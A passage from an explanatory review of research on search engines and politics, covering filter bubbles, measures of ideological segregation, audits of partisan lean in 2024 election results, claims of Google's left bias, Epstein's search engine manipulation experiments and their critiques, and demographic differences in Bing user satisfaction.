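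Suppose a conservative gets a results page that scores −0.10, dislikes it, and rewords the query to get one that scores +0.20. The extension would record both pages, and the person's average exposure would rise to +0.05. Google could have shown the same two pages to anyone who typed those queries, so the rise would be selective exposure even though it is counted in the measure of what Google showed.

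People click on high-ranked results partly because they are high-ranked, so a click doesn't reflect only their taste. Ulloa and Kacperski (2022), in *Search engine effects on news consumption*, compared the influence of rank and taste by tracking 280 people for about two months in 2021. They used the first half of the data to see which news sites each person already visited, and the second half to see which news results the person chose on Google.

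Results near the top were much more likely to get clicks, but familiarity made no detectable difference. Familiarity also had no detectable effect in a larger analysis of 5,380 news results (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no effect; 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.12). People relied less on rank for news than for other things, choosing the top result 32% of the time when it was news and 47% when it was not.

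Strong Republicans' preference for right-leaning results may still be consistent with this finding, because a conservative can prefer conservative sources without preferring the ones they already read. People can go straight to their usual newspaper, so they may search mostly for things they don't expect to find there. Ulloa and Kacperski also averaged over all their participants, which would dilute a preference that only strong partisans have.

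### Measuring ideological segregation

The gap in average scores is one way to describe how far apart two groups' news diets are. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, used another, the isolation index, which researchers originally developed to study racial segregation. It requires two steps. An outlet's conservative share is the percentage of its visits that come from conservatives, leaving out people who are neither conservative nor liberal. A person's conservative exposure is the average conservative share of the outlets that person visits. Then:

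isolation index = average exposure of conservatives − average exposure of liberals

The index is 0 if both groups visit the same outlets in the same proportions, and 100 if they have no outlets in common.

People can have varied diets and still be segregated. Imagine equal numbers of liberals and conservatives who each make ten visits to three newspapers.

| | Left paper | Centre paper | Right paper |
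|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by each liberal | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Visits by each conservative | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Conservative share of visits | 14% | 50% | 86% |

The average exposure of conservatives is 0.1 × 14 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 86, or 68%. For liberals it is 32%, so the isolation index is 36. Everyone in this example reads all three papers, including the one that mostly serves the other side.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose half the liberals and half the conservatives read only paper A, and the rest read only paper B. Conservatives make up 50% of the visits to each paper, so the index is 0, even though each person reads only one paper. If paper A is fiercely partisan, half the population reads only fiercely partisan news. Counting how many sources people use can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring segregation, and both can be correct.

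Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated the index for 119 American news and opinion websites in 2009. Conservatives had an average exposure of 60.6% and liberals 53.1%, so the index was 7.5 percentage points. They compared this with the index for other media and for people's personal contacts.

| Source of news or contact | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
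| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| People at work | 16.8 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

(A summary by Gentzkow puts local newspapers at 4.8, which doesn't change the order.)

Online segregation was low partly because large, fairly centrist sites such as Yahoo News had most of the visitors, and partly because people who visited extreme sites also visited other sites. Readers of Rush Limbaugh's website, for example, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the New York Times site. The figure of 7.5 covers all visits, however people reached the sites, so it doesn't measure how much search contributed.

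### News reached through search

In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) distinguished news reading that came through search from reading that came by other routes. They analysed the browsing of about 50,000 regular readers of online news in the United States between March and May 2013, using records from a Microsoft add-on for Internet Explorer. They scored each of 100 outlets by the estimated fraction of its readers who had voted Republican. Among the most popular outlets, scores ranged from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for Newsmax.

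Their measure of segregation is the typical distance between the average scores of two readers chosen at random:

segregation = √(average of (reader 1's score − reader 2's score)²) = √2 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across readers. For opinion articles that people reached through search, σ was 0.14, so segregation was 1.41 × 0.14, or 0.20.

| Route to the article | Segregation, news reports | Segregation, opinion | Share of news report reading | Share of opinion reading |
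|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct visit | 0.11 | 0.13 | 79% | 67% |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 | 14% | 23% |
| Social media and web email | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6% | 10% |
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Search had the highest segregation for opinion articles and tied with social media for the highest for news reports. A distance of 0.20 is similar to the distance between CNN and the conservative National Review. But opinion articles reached through search made up only about 1% of the news people read. Most of what they read was ordinary reports, for which search was barely more segregated than direct visits.

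Flaxman and colleagues also found that people saw more from the opposite side when they used search than when they visited sites directly. An example using some of their outlet scores shows how both findings can be true. Suppose one person visits only CNN (0.42) directly and another visits only NBC News (0.50), which puts them 0.08 apart. Through search, the first reads the New York Times (0.31), the Huffington Post (0.35) and Fox News (0.59), for an average of 0.42. The second reads Fox News, Newsmax (0.61) and the Huffington Post, for an average of 0.52. Their averages are now 0.10 apart, although each person has read something from the other side.

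Apart from centrists, readers still got less than 5% of their partisan articles from the opposing side. Most people read a narrow range of news because they kept returning to the same site. About 78% of readers got the majority of their news from a single publication.

Flaxman and colleagues could not determine why search was more segregated, but they suggest personalisation, differences in how people word their searches, and people's choice of links from the same results. The higher segregation could also reflect differences between readers that are unrelated to their politics, because their measure compares any two readers, whereas the isolation index compares liberals with conservatives. In the example with papers A and B, if the papers' wider audiences gave them scores of 0.30 and 0.60, Flaxman and colleagues' measure would be 0.21 even though the isolation index is 0.

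Location could create such a difference. The researchers scored outlets by how their popularity varied between Democratic and Republican counties, and the list includes regional newspapers such as the San Francisco Chronicle and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. If search engines simply led people to their local newspapers more often, the distance between readers would grow, as it did between cities in Matter and Hodler's audit.

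### Different effects on left and right in Spain

Cardenal, Aguilar-Paredes and colleagues (2019), in *Digital Technologies and Selective Exposure*, reached a more favourable overall conclusion about Google. They tracked 408 people in Spain for three months in 2015 and asked them where they stood politically. After excluding moderates, they found that overall, visits to major news sites from Google were less likely to match people's own political side than direct visits.

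However, the average combines opposite effects for the left and the right. For people on the left, the predicted chance that a visit matched their politics was 27% for direct visits and 17% for visits from Google. For people on the right, it was 43% for direct visits and 48% for visits from Google. The left made up about three-quarters of the data, so the overall result mostly describes them.

One explanation, which Cardenal and colleagues suggest, is that conservatives may type the name of their usual newspaper into Google, while people on the left more often search for a subject. Flaxman and colleagues counted a search for an outlet's name as a direct visit, but Cardenal and colleagues appear to have counted any visit that came straight from Google as a Google visit. Part of the higher figure for the Spanish right could therefore come from people who used Google only to reach a newspaper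 they had already chosen.

Alternatively, Google may have shown everyone more right-leaning outlets. Left-leaning users' visits would then match their politics less often and right-leaning users' visits more often, which is the pattern Cardenal and colleagues found. This would be a skew in everyone's results, not a filter bubble. The researchers also raise this possibility, but they recorded only the sites people visited, so they could not check what Google had shown.

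### More sources and more mixed audiences

Ulloa and Kacperski measured how many news sources search adds to people's reading. Their participants read an average of 8.9 news sites over the two months, excluding visits that came from Google. Articles reached through Google Search added 2.9 more sites, an increase of 32%, but only 2% more visits.

Some increase was inevitable, because additional visits can never reduce the number of different sites. But the increase was strikingly large for the number of visits, which fits with people's direct news reading being concentrated on a few sites. Each person's three favourite sites accounted for 88% of their visits outside Google on average, while the three sites Google showed them most often accounted for 56% of the news results they saw.

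The audiences that reached sites through search were also more politically mixed. Ulloa and Kacperski measured this by the variance of visitors' positions on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), which averaged 3.59 for visits from Google Search and 2.92 for visits that did not involve Google. More mixed audiences generally mean less segregation between left and right, so this result suggests the opposite of what Flaxman and colleagues found. The difference could come from the eight years between the studies, from the countries' media, or from the measure, since Flaxman and colleagues did not know the politics of the readers they studied.

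In survey research by Fletcher and Nielsen, cited by Ulloa and Kacperski and by Cardenal and colleagues, people who used search engines to find news reported using more sources, with a more even balance between left and right, than people who did not. But self-reports are a weak guide to behaviour. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* explains that people overstate how much news they read because reading news seems admirable, and that they struggle to remember what they read online, especially when they reached it through a search engine or social media.

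### Search compared with what?

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears once it is clear what each one compares.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues | Links that people saw and links that they chose | Choices were more partisan |
| Flaxman and colleagues | Articles reached through search and by other routes | Search had more distance between readers, and more opposing material for each |
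| Cardenal and colleagues | Visits from Google and direct visits | Google had fewer same-side visits on the left and more on the right |
| Ulloa and Kacperski | News diets with and without visits from Google | Search added sources and more mixed audiences |
| Fletcher and Nielsen | People who use search for news and people who don't | Search users reported more varied sources |

The last comparison is between different people. Those who search for news may be more interested in it, and so would read more sources even without search engines. The other studies mostly avoid this problem by comparing how the same people behave on different routes to news, but people use those routes for different purposes. Someone may visit a favourite site for the morning headlines and use Google to look for opinions about abortion. If people disagree more about abortion than about the headlines, search will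 look more segregated whatever the engine does.

It is also uncertain what people would read if they could not search. Ulloa and Kacperski removed the visits that came from Google and left everything else unchanged, but without a search engine, people might look for the same information on their favourite site, ask friends on social media, or give up. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly held offline media use constant when they estimated that removing the internet would lower the isolation index across all media from 4.9 to 3.8. Many people who lost online news would presumably turn to television or newspapers. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard even to say what the right alternative would be.

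Estimates of how much of people's news comes through search also vary. Flaxman and colleagues put it at 14% for ordinary news reports, and Cardenal and colleagues attributed 7% of visits to Google. In Ulloa and Kacperski's data, under 2% of the news pages people visited were reached directly from Google Search, but 17% were reached directly or indirectly through one of Google's services. Different counting rules explain some of the variation. If someone finds an article through Google and then reads three related ones on the same site, Flaxman and colleagues credit all four to search, while a count of direct clicks includes only the first. Direct clicks can therefore understate how much of a person's reading began with a search.

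Testing the filter bubble claim requires comparing personalised with unpersonalised search, and none of the five comparisons does this. Search could make people's news more varied than direct visits do even if personalisation reduced that variety. For example, a person might read two outlets directly and find five more through personalised search, when unpersonalised search would have shown them seven more. Search would still have added to the outlets they read, but with two fewer than it would have without personalisation. A browsing study could measure that loss by also saving an unpersonalised results page for each search.

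## Political lean that every searcher sees

If Google stopped tailoring results to individuals, everyone who searched for the same words in the same place would see the same results, apart from noise, but those results could still lean left or right. Although this shared lean is not a filter bubble, it could matter more in an election because it would push everyone in the same direction. Tailoring that pushed liberals further left and conservatives further right would largely cancel out in the vote count.

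Two audits that looked for a shared lean before the 2024 elections seem to contradict each other. One found that Google shows mostly left-leaning news outlets, while the other found that it gives extra attention to the radical right in Europe and to Republican issues in the United States.

### Google and Bing before the US election

Makhortykh and colleagues, whose audit found only limited effects of location, mainly studied the lean of the results themselves. They ran automated browsers about once a month from June to October 2024, and almost daily from October 23 to November 10. Twenty browsers in each location entered each candidate's name at the same moment. Every browser cleared its cookies after each search, so the engines had no personal history to use. Some queries were neutral, such as "elections united states", while others named Republicans ("donald trump", "jd vance") or Democrats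 ("kamala harris", "tim walz").

News outlets supplied the largest share of the 305,901 results. About half of the news results came from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check places at least somewhat to the left, and 15% to 35% came from outlets it places to the right. Fox News was the only right-leaning outlet among the ten most common. This lean appeared whichever party the query named. In the monthly Bing searches, for example, left-leaning outlets made up an estimated 61.2% of news results for Democratic names and 52.5% for Republican ones.

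Queries that named a Republican brought up more right-leaning outlets than neutral queries did. The table shows the factor by which naming a Republican multiplied the odds that a news result came from a right-leaning outlet. Makhortykh and colleagues call the Top Stories box the Newsblock, and their figures for it include some social media posts.

| Part of the page | Monthly searches | Daily searches |
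|---|---|---|
| Bing, ordinary links | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| Google, ordinary links | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| Google, Top Stories | 3.13 | 2.79 |

The odds are the share of right-leaning results divided by the share of all other results. If 10% of Top Stories for a neutral query came from right-leaning outlets, the odds would be 10/90, and multiplying them by 3.13 would raise the share to about 26%.

Anyone who searches for Trump, Democrat or Republican, will get the extra right-leaning outlets. Makhortykh and colleagues conclude that the two engines mirror the partisan divides in American media, but this pattern would lead Democrats and Republicans to see different outlets only if people mostly searched for their own side's candidates.

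The figures are also less certain than their narrow margins of error suggest. The researchers used only three Republican queries, and twenty browsers that send the same query from the same place get much the same page. Their models account for differences between browsers but not for the choice of candidate names, so searching for another Republican could have given a rather different result.

Top Stories was much less stable than the ordinary links. On November 3, the share of left-leaning outlets was 13.5 points higher for Democratic names than for Republican ones. The next day it was 17.8 points lower for Democratic names than for Republican ones, so an auditor who searched on only one of those days would have been wrong about the other.

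### Four engines and two chatbots

In their audit of the 2024 elections, Damião and colleagues counted which parties and issues appeared in headlines and web addresses, instead of rating the outlets. During the week before each vote, their bots searched from 15 US counties and from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, collecting about 4,360 first pages of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The team also gathered 205 answers from the chatbots Copilot and ChatGPT. No query named a party or candidate; typical ones were "european parliament elections" and "who should I vote for US elections 2024".

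The radical right was mentioned more than any other European political family in the results of all four engines. On DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, it got more mentions than all the other families together. On Google, its share of mentions exceeded its share of past votes and of current polls by at least 30 points, and its share of media coverage by 17 points. The pattern held across queries and in nearly every country, including Ireland and Portugal, where these parties were weak, but not in Google's results in Germany and Austria.

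These shares cover only the results that mentioned a party or politician, and most results did not. On Bing, 7% of the European results did. If each engine supplied about a quarter of the 11,640 European results, Bing's shares are based on roughly 200 results, and many of those would be the same article shown to several bots.

The 17-point excess over media coverage is the most telling figure because it suggests that Google added to what journalists were already doing. But the two samples aren't fully comparable. The media sample came from popular outlets in the five countries and covered the two months before the vote, while the searches took place in the last week, when headlines about a radical-right surge may have been more common. Some of the bots also searched in English, which could have brought up international outlets that the media sample left out.

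Damião and colleagues offer several other explanations. People may click more on pages about the radical right or search for it more often, radical-right parties may be better at getting their pages ranked highly, or the search companies may have adjusted their systems. The researchers point out that the first two explanations are circular, since people may click on and search for these parties partly because the engines show them.

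In the United States, the engines' results mentioned the two parties about equally, with a small but consistent excess of Republicans. The larger difference was in the issues. On Google, 83% of the issue results concerned topics that matter more to Republican voters, or 62% when the economy is excluded. The other three engines were much more balanced. American newspapers also gave more space to these topics, but their skew was smaller than Google's.

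The chatbots were somewhat more balanced than the search engines. ChatGPT mentioned Europe's radical right more than votes or polls would predict, but not more than the media did. Copilot closely resembled Bing on American issues.

### Why both audits can be right

If a CNN article about Trump's immigration plans appeared on Google's first page, Makhortykh and colleagues would count it as a result from a left-leaning outlet. Damião and colleagues would count it as a mention of a Republican and of an issue that Republican voters care about. A page with eight results, all about immigration and six from left-leaning outlets, would be 75% left-leaning by the first method and 100% Republican by the second.

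The two audits therefore don't contradict each other. Damião and colleagues acknowledge that many of the mentions they counted may come from left-leaning sources or be negative. Neither audit measured whether the articles favoured a candidate. *Patterns in Search Results for Queries about the 2024 US Election* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a similar point that Makhortykh made at a conference in June 2026. He said that left-leaning media came first overall, but that this might not mean coverage of right-wing candidates was negative.

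### The charge that Google favours the left

American conservatives have accused Google for years of favouring left-leaning outlets. They usually support the charge by looking up the political label of each outlet in a list of results or headlines and counting the labels. PJ Media, a conservative blog, used such a count to claim that liberal sites got 96% of the results for "Trump" on Google's news page, according to The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics*.

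The most widely publicised recent count comes from the Media Research Center, an organisation founded in 1987 to document liberal media bias. In NewsBusters' *314-11*, it examined the top 20 morning stories on Google News in February 2026 and counted 314 from outlets on the left, 162 from the centre and 11 from the right. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt promoted the findings, according to Mediaite's *Karoline Leavitt Pushes Right-Wing Report Claiming Google News is ‘Massively Biased’*.

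The labels in that count come from AllSides, which also publishes its own counts. Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories* gives the AllSides figures for Google News in 2025, and The Dallas Express gives them for Bing News and Yahoo News.

| Count | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides, Google Search, 2024 | 68% | 16% at most |
| AllSides, Google News, 2025 | 73% | 1% |
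| AllSides, Bing News | 72% | 5% |
| AllSides, Yahoo News | 53% | 2% |
| Media Research Center, Google News, February 2026 | 64.5% | 2.2% |

Left-leaning outlets predominate both in the counts and in the findings of Makhortykh and colleagues, so the basic observation is sound. But most of the counts cover news pages, which are a different product from web search. Right-leaning outlets have a much smaller share of those pages than of the search results in the academic audit, where their share never fell below about 15%.

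The Media Research Center's percentages also leave out some stories. Twenty stories a day for 28 days make 560, but its three categories add up to 487. The other 73 presumably came from outlets without a rating. Including them would lower the left's share to 56% and the right's to 2%.

Other claims rely on a single search, which can be very unrepresentative. In October 2024, NewsBusters complained that it had to go through 13 pages of results for one query about the presidential race before it reached Fox News. But in Makhortykh and colleagues' audit, which covered the same month, Fox News was one of the ten most common news sources on the first pages of Google and Bing results.

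Google's main answer is that it judges quality, not politics. It told The Economist that the 10,000 people who rate sources for its search engine assess expertise and trustworthiness but not ideology. That describes what raters are told to do, but they could still trust outlets they agree with, or a neutral standard of quality could still favour one side.

Google also disputed a 2026 Media Research Center report that accused it of shielding Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate in Michigan, from critical stories. Straight Arrow News concluded that the AllSides figures support the general claim that news aggregators lean left, but not the claim that Google protected this candidate. Counting outlets cannot establish that Google left out critical stories it would otherwise have shown, which is what protecting him would require.

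### Supply, quality or favouritism

These counts treat an equal split between left and right as neutral, which is one of several possible baselines. In Media Bias/Fact Check's *Google News results favor left-leaning media, report finds* (2018), AllSides's own chief executive, John Gable, said the results lean left because most online news, and most of the news people read online, comes from a left perspective. If so, an engine that picked articles at random would also lean left.

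Differences in reliability could add to the effect of supply. Suppose that left-leaning outlets publish 70 articles on a subject, 60 of them reliable, and right-leaning outlets publish 30, 15 of them reliable. An engine that picked articles at random would show 70% left-leaning articles. One that picked only reliable articles would show 80% (60 out of 75). An engine that ignored reliability and hid 12 of the 30 right-leaning articles for political reasons would also show about 80% (70 out of 88). Auditors therefore can't tell from the percentage alone whether an engine favors reliable articles or left-leaning ones.

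The Economist tried to separate the two explanations. It found that sites with high scores from fact-checking groups drew a larger share of their visitors from search engines than low-scoring sites did. This fits Google's account, but it would also fit political favouritism if the high-scoring sites were mostly on the left. The Economist therefore compared each news site's share of search results with a statistical prediction based partly on the site's output. If Google suppressed conservative sites, their shares should have been lower than predicted. The Economist concluded that Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics. This is better evidence than any of the counts, although a test that relies on fact-checkers' scores would miss a political bias that the fact-checkers share with Google.

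Makhortykh and colleagues suggest a more specific version of the quality explanation, in which search engines may have ranked prominent right-leaning outlets lower as less reliable after their coverage of the 2020 election caused several controversies. The audit did not test this. Doing so would require comparing the same outlets' positions before and after the controversies.

Robertson and colleagues found in 2018 that the order of Google's results shifted its search pages somewhat to the right, the opposite of what one would expect if Google pushed conservative sites down the page. Academic audits have also found that Bing leans left. Because Google and Microsoft compete and have separate staff and ranking systems, a shared cause, such as the supply of articles or similar standards of quality, is more plausible than a political decision inside Google. A shared cause doesn't fully explain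 the lean, though, because AllSides found more "Lean Left" outlets on Google than on Bing or Yahoo in 2024.

The supply explanation is weaker in Europe. Media coverage accounts for some of the radical right's prominence on Google, but comparing the two still leaves the 17-point excess. Nobody has yet tested whether source quality could explain it.

### Whether rankings can change votes

In *America's Digital Shield*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, the American psychologist Robert Epstein (2023) claimed that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. Epstein studies what he calls the search engine manipulation effect, the power of biased rankings to change the preferences of undecided voters. He ran the original 2015 experiments with Ronald Robertson, who later led several of the audits of Google.

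In the first experiment, 102 people in San Diego read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine, which gave everyone the same 30 real results on five pages but varied the order by group. One group saw results favouring Gillard first, another saw results favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Participants then said again whom they would vote for.

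Epstein and Robertson measured the effect by what they call vote manipulation power:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Across the two biased groups combined, x is the number of people who, before the search, supported the candidate their ranking favoured, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. The table shows the result for each of the five experiments and for a 2015 replication.

| Experiment | People | Candidates | VMP |
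|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, fully biased ranking | 102 | Australian | 48.4% |
| San Diego, fourth result swapped | 102 | Australian | 63.3% |
| San Diego, third result swapped | 102 | Australian | 36.7% |
| United States, online | 2,100 | Australian | 37.1% |
| India, during the 2014 election | 2,150 | Indian | 10.6% |
| Replication, online | 1,200 | British | 39.0% |

The swaps disguised the bias by placing one result favoring the other candidate near the top. In the first experiment, 25% of people in the biased groups showed signs of noticing the bias. When the third result was swapped, nobody showed these signs.

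### How large the effect is

Katharina Zweig, who also worked on the German data donation, argues in *Watching the watchers* that the percentages greatly exaggerate the effect. She objects that the measure combines the shifts towards both candidates, although a real search engine could favour only one.

In the online experiment with Australian candidates, Gillard's votes rose from 317 to 489 in the group whose ranking favoured her, and Abbott's rose from 384 to 472 in the group whose ranking favoured him. Combined, votes for the favoured candidates rose from 701 to 961, or by 37.1%. But the net gain of 260 votes was among 1,400 people, so the rankings moved 18.6% of them. Epstein and Robertson were wrong to describe the 37.1% as the proportion of undecided voters that a ranking can sway.

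Zweig also points out that Gillard gained votes even in the control group, which suggests that the articles themselves made her look better. This strengthens the experiment, because the control group's 44 extra votes for Gillard show the effect of reading without a biased ranking. Subtracting them leaves Gillard with a gain of 128 out of 700 in the group whose ranking favoured her, and the same correction gives Abbott a gain of 132 in his. Ranking therefore moved about 18% of people towards Gillard and 19% towards Abbott.

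The larger percentage also has a legitimate use. Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn as:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. If i is 80%, u is 10% and VMP is 37.1%, the margin is about 3 points. This is roughly right in a close race between two candidates, because each voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes. If 18.6% of the undecided voters online switch, about 1.5% of all voters change sides and the margin changes by about 3 points.

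With three candidates, the measure is much harder to interpret, and Zweig shows that it can exceed 100%. In India, the favoured candidates gained a net 77 votes from the rankings among 2,150 people, or 3.6%. For individual candidates, the gain ranged from about 2% to 4% of the group. The India experiment is the most realistic of the original experiments because participants knew the candidates well and were about to vote in a real election.

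The best-known figures are the least reliable. Zweig traces the claim that rankings can shift preferences by "20% or more" to the Indian experiment, where the VMP rises from 10.6% to 19.8% if one removes 56 people who turned against the favoured candidate. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search engine could identify such people and not show them the biased ranking, but this is speculation about a more sophisticated manipulation than the one they tested.

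The 80% figure comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American online experiment (Zweig mistakenly places it in India). Its margin of error implies that it is based on only about 20 people who supported the favoured candidate at the start. Since Epstein and Robertson examined many subgroups, at least one was likely to show a very large effect by chance.

### Objections and replications

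The rankings in these experiments were far more one-sided than anything the audits have found. In the undisguised version, every result on the first page favoured the same candidate. The disguised versions were less one-sided, but they still gave one candidate five of the first six results. Nobody knows whether a slight lean would have a proportionately small effect or none.

Most participants also knew almost nothing about the candidates. Americans rated their familiarity with the Australians at between 1 and 2 out of 10, so almost any information could have changed their minds. In the large American experiment, the VMP was 38.7% among people with low familiarity and 19.3% among those with high familiarity, and in India it was lower still. Voters often know little about candidates for minor offices, though, so the American figures may be a better guide to those elections.

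The participants also voted right after using one search engine for a few minutes, with no competing information from campaign advertisements or arguments with friends and no time to forget what they had read. Epstein and Robertson reply that campaigns can answer each other's advertisements but cannot answer a biased ranking on the dominant search engine. This is true of the ranking itself, but a campaign can still reach the same voters in other ways. The Indian participants had lived through an election campaign, which may be another reason their preferences shifted less.

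A more recent paper, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, argues that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces increasingly large shifts. If so, one short session could understate the effect of months of biased results, though voters would also see opposing information during those months.

Other experiments have produced similar results, though several come from the same institute. In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay. They recruited 1,137 people without strong views on the subject they were shown. Support for the opinion favoured by the search results rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. The 25.0% increase for artificial intelligence was a rise from 124 to 155 supporters among the 246 people in the biased groups, a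 net shift of 12.6% of those groups.

*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports a behavioural study in which participants saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order. The degree of bias predicted how far their opinions moved only when they clicked through to the articles. The list alone had no detectable effect, which suggests that rankings affect opinions mainly by influencing what people read. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments on caffeine and nuclear energy, people who saw different results also came away with different beliefs.

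### What warnings do

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested whether warnings reduce that effect. They recruited 3,600 people online in the days before the British election of May 2015 and used pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. A third saw no warning, a third saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and a third saw the banner plus a label on every result.

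| Warning | VMP |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0% |
| Banner | 22.1% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% |

The labels probably worked by changing what people read. Participants who saw them spent more time on lower-ranked results, especially around the point where the list switched from one candidate to the other. But about a third of the effect remained even with the most detailed warning.

Noticing the bias without a warning did not protect people from it. The VMP was 67.9% among people whose comments showed they had noticed the bias and 36.8% among the rest. Epstein and colleagues had found the same pattern before, but the 67.9% figure is imprecise because it rests on fewer than 30 initial supporters of the favoured candidates.

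Only a list that alternated between the candidates prevented the effect. Epstein and colleagues compare this alternation to an equal-time rule and suggest that search results about elections might need regulation. Such a rule is easy to apply to 30 pages that independent raters have already scored for and against two candidates. On a live search engine, someone would have to rate new pages continuously, and there is no obvious way to alternate results for a European election with many parties.

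### What would show that an engine has changed votes

The experiments are good evidence that a strongly biased ranking can persuade people who know little about a choice, but they do not show that Google has used such a ranking. Epstein recognises that this is a separate question and relies on a monitoring network to answer it. By late 2023, the network was recording the search results and other content that more than 13,000 registered voters saw on their own computers.

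Monitoring can reveal a lean in what voters see, but it does not show how many votes changed as a result. Nobody has observed the 2.6 million votes that Epstein attributes to Google, for example. To estimate such a number, researchers would have to show that the pages favoured a candidate, not merely that they came from outlets on one side. They would also need to know how many undecided voters searched and read those pages, and have a realistic estimate of the effect on them. Assuming the 18.6% shift from the American experiment gives about five times as many votes as assuming the 3.6% shift from India.

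Evidence that Google acted deliberately is even harder to obtain. Epstein says Google turned off the political bias in its search results the day three senators sent its chief executive a letter. Such a sudden change doesn't by itself show intent, because Top Stories can change sharply from one day to the next. In Makhortykh and colleagues' audit, the party whose names returned the larger share of left-leaning outlets switched overnight, and a change in the news could be enough to cause that.

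Google's search results could affect voters even if Google didn't intend it. If more websites linked to flattering articles about one candidate, a search engine that uses links to rank pages would place those articles higher. This would shift as many votes as if an employee had put the results in that order by hand.

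## Demographic skew among searchers and in the portrayal of groups

Search engines can also treat demographic groups unequally. An engine might give older or poorer people less useful results than everyone else. Or it might show everyone the same results but portray some group unfairly, as when nearly all the pictures for "CEO" show men. Researchers know much less about the first problem, which is the only one that depends on who is searching.

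### Whether some searchers get worse service

The age and gender on a Google account made no difference to search results in the 2012 experiments by Hannak and colleagues. But a page can be the same for everyone and still suit one group better than another. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues (2017) looked for such differences by comparing how satisfied different groups were with Bing. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing, so they could use records that outsiders can't get. The records covered 32 million results pages seen over two weeks in February 2016 by 4 million people in the United States who had given their age and gender when they registered.

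The team couldn't ask 4 million Bing users whether they were satisfied, so it inferred satisfaction from four measures: how often people reworded a query, how many results they clicked, how many of those pages they stayed on for more than 30 seconds, and a score that combined the outcome of the search with the effort it took. Men and women appeared equally satisfied. Older people appeared more satisfied than younger people on all four measures.

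That gap could have causes other than better service. Older people more often searched for a particular website (30% of their queries, against 13% for younger people), which is an easy request to satisfy. They may also read more slowly, and so pass the 30-second mark on pages that don't help them. Mehrotra and colleagues tried three ways to separate poorer service from differences like these.

The researchers first kept only searches for a particular website in which people typed the same query, saw the same first eight results and ended on the same one. Most of the age gap disappeared, which suggests that differences in what people searched for had caused it. But because the matching keeps only successful searches, it also excludes much of the evidence that would reveal poor service. If Bing had shown younger people worse results for the same query, their results pages would not have matched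 those of older people. If younger people had given up more often, their failed searches would have been left out because they did not end on the right result.

The second method, a statistical model, included failed searches. It predicted each sign of satisfaction from the searcher's age and gender and from the topic and difficulty of the query. Older people still appeared slightly more satisfied. However, the model could not account for what people wanted from a query, and a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old may want different things from a search about retirement planning.

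For the third method, the team paired searches for the same query by people from different groups. They counted one search as more satisfying only if the signs of satisfaction differed by much more than the model's age and gender effects could explain. The probability that one group's search would be counted as more satisfying than another's ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, where 0.5 means no difference.

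Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that men and women were equally satisfied and that older people were slightly more satisfied than younger ones. They found a similar age pattern in 2011 data for an unnamed leading competitor, though they had only click data for it. Because two separately built engines showed the same pattern, the researchers suspect that it comes from people's habits rather than the service. That seems likely, but both engines could also be worse at guessing what younger people mean by the same words.

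### Groups without data

The Bing audit covers only age and gender. People under 18 made up less than 1% of the users, and the team excluded everyone over 74. The team also excluded anyone whose stated age or gender did not match what a model predicted from their searches. This filter removed false registrations, but also people whose searches are unusual for their age or gender, and an engine might serve those people worst.

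The audit does not cover race, income, education or disability, and other audits provide little evidence on them. Bandy classed only five of 25 search audits as tests of discrimination. Two of the five examined how results portray people, and three examined how job and freelancing sites rank workers. None compared the results that different groups of searchers receive.

Researchers have tested directly for racial differences in advertisements. In a 2020 study by Asplund and colleagues, which Bandy summarises, synthetic users with the browsing habits of white Americans saw more housing advertisements, while those with the habits of African Americans saw more advertisements for predatory rent-to-own schemes. Because advertisers choose whom to target, this is poor evidence about the ordinary links on a results page.

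*Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) found one indirect sign that the same results can serve racial groups unequally. Among the 643 Americans whose image searches were collected, Black participants were about nine percentage points more likely than others to include the word "Black" when they searched for pictures of people. Someone who searches for "fall outfits" and sees mostly light-skinned models may have to search again for "fall outfits for black women", which is extra work even if the engine treats every searcher alike. This is only a possibility, since fewer than 50 participants were Black and the researchers did not ask why anyone added the word. Bing's records could be used to test it on a large scale, because rewording a query was one of the four signs, but only if the researchers knew the searchers' race.

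### Men and women at work

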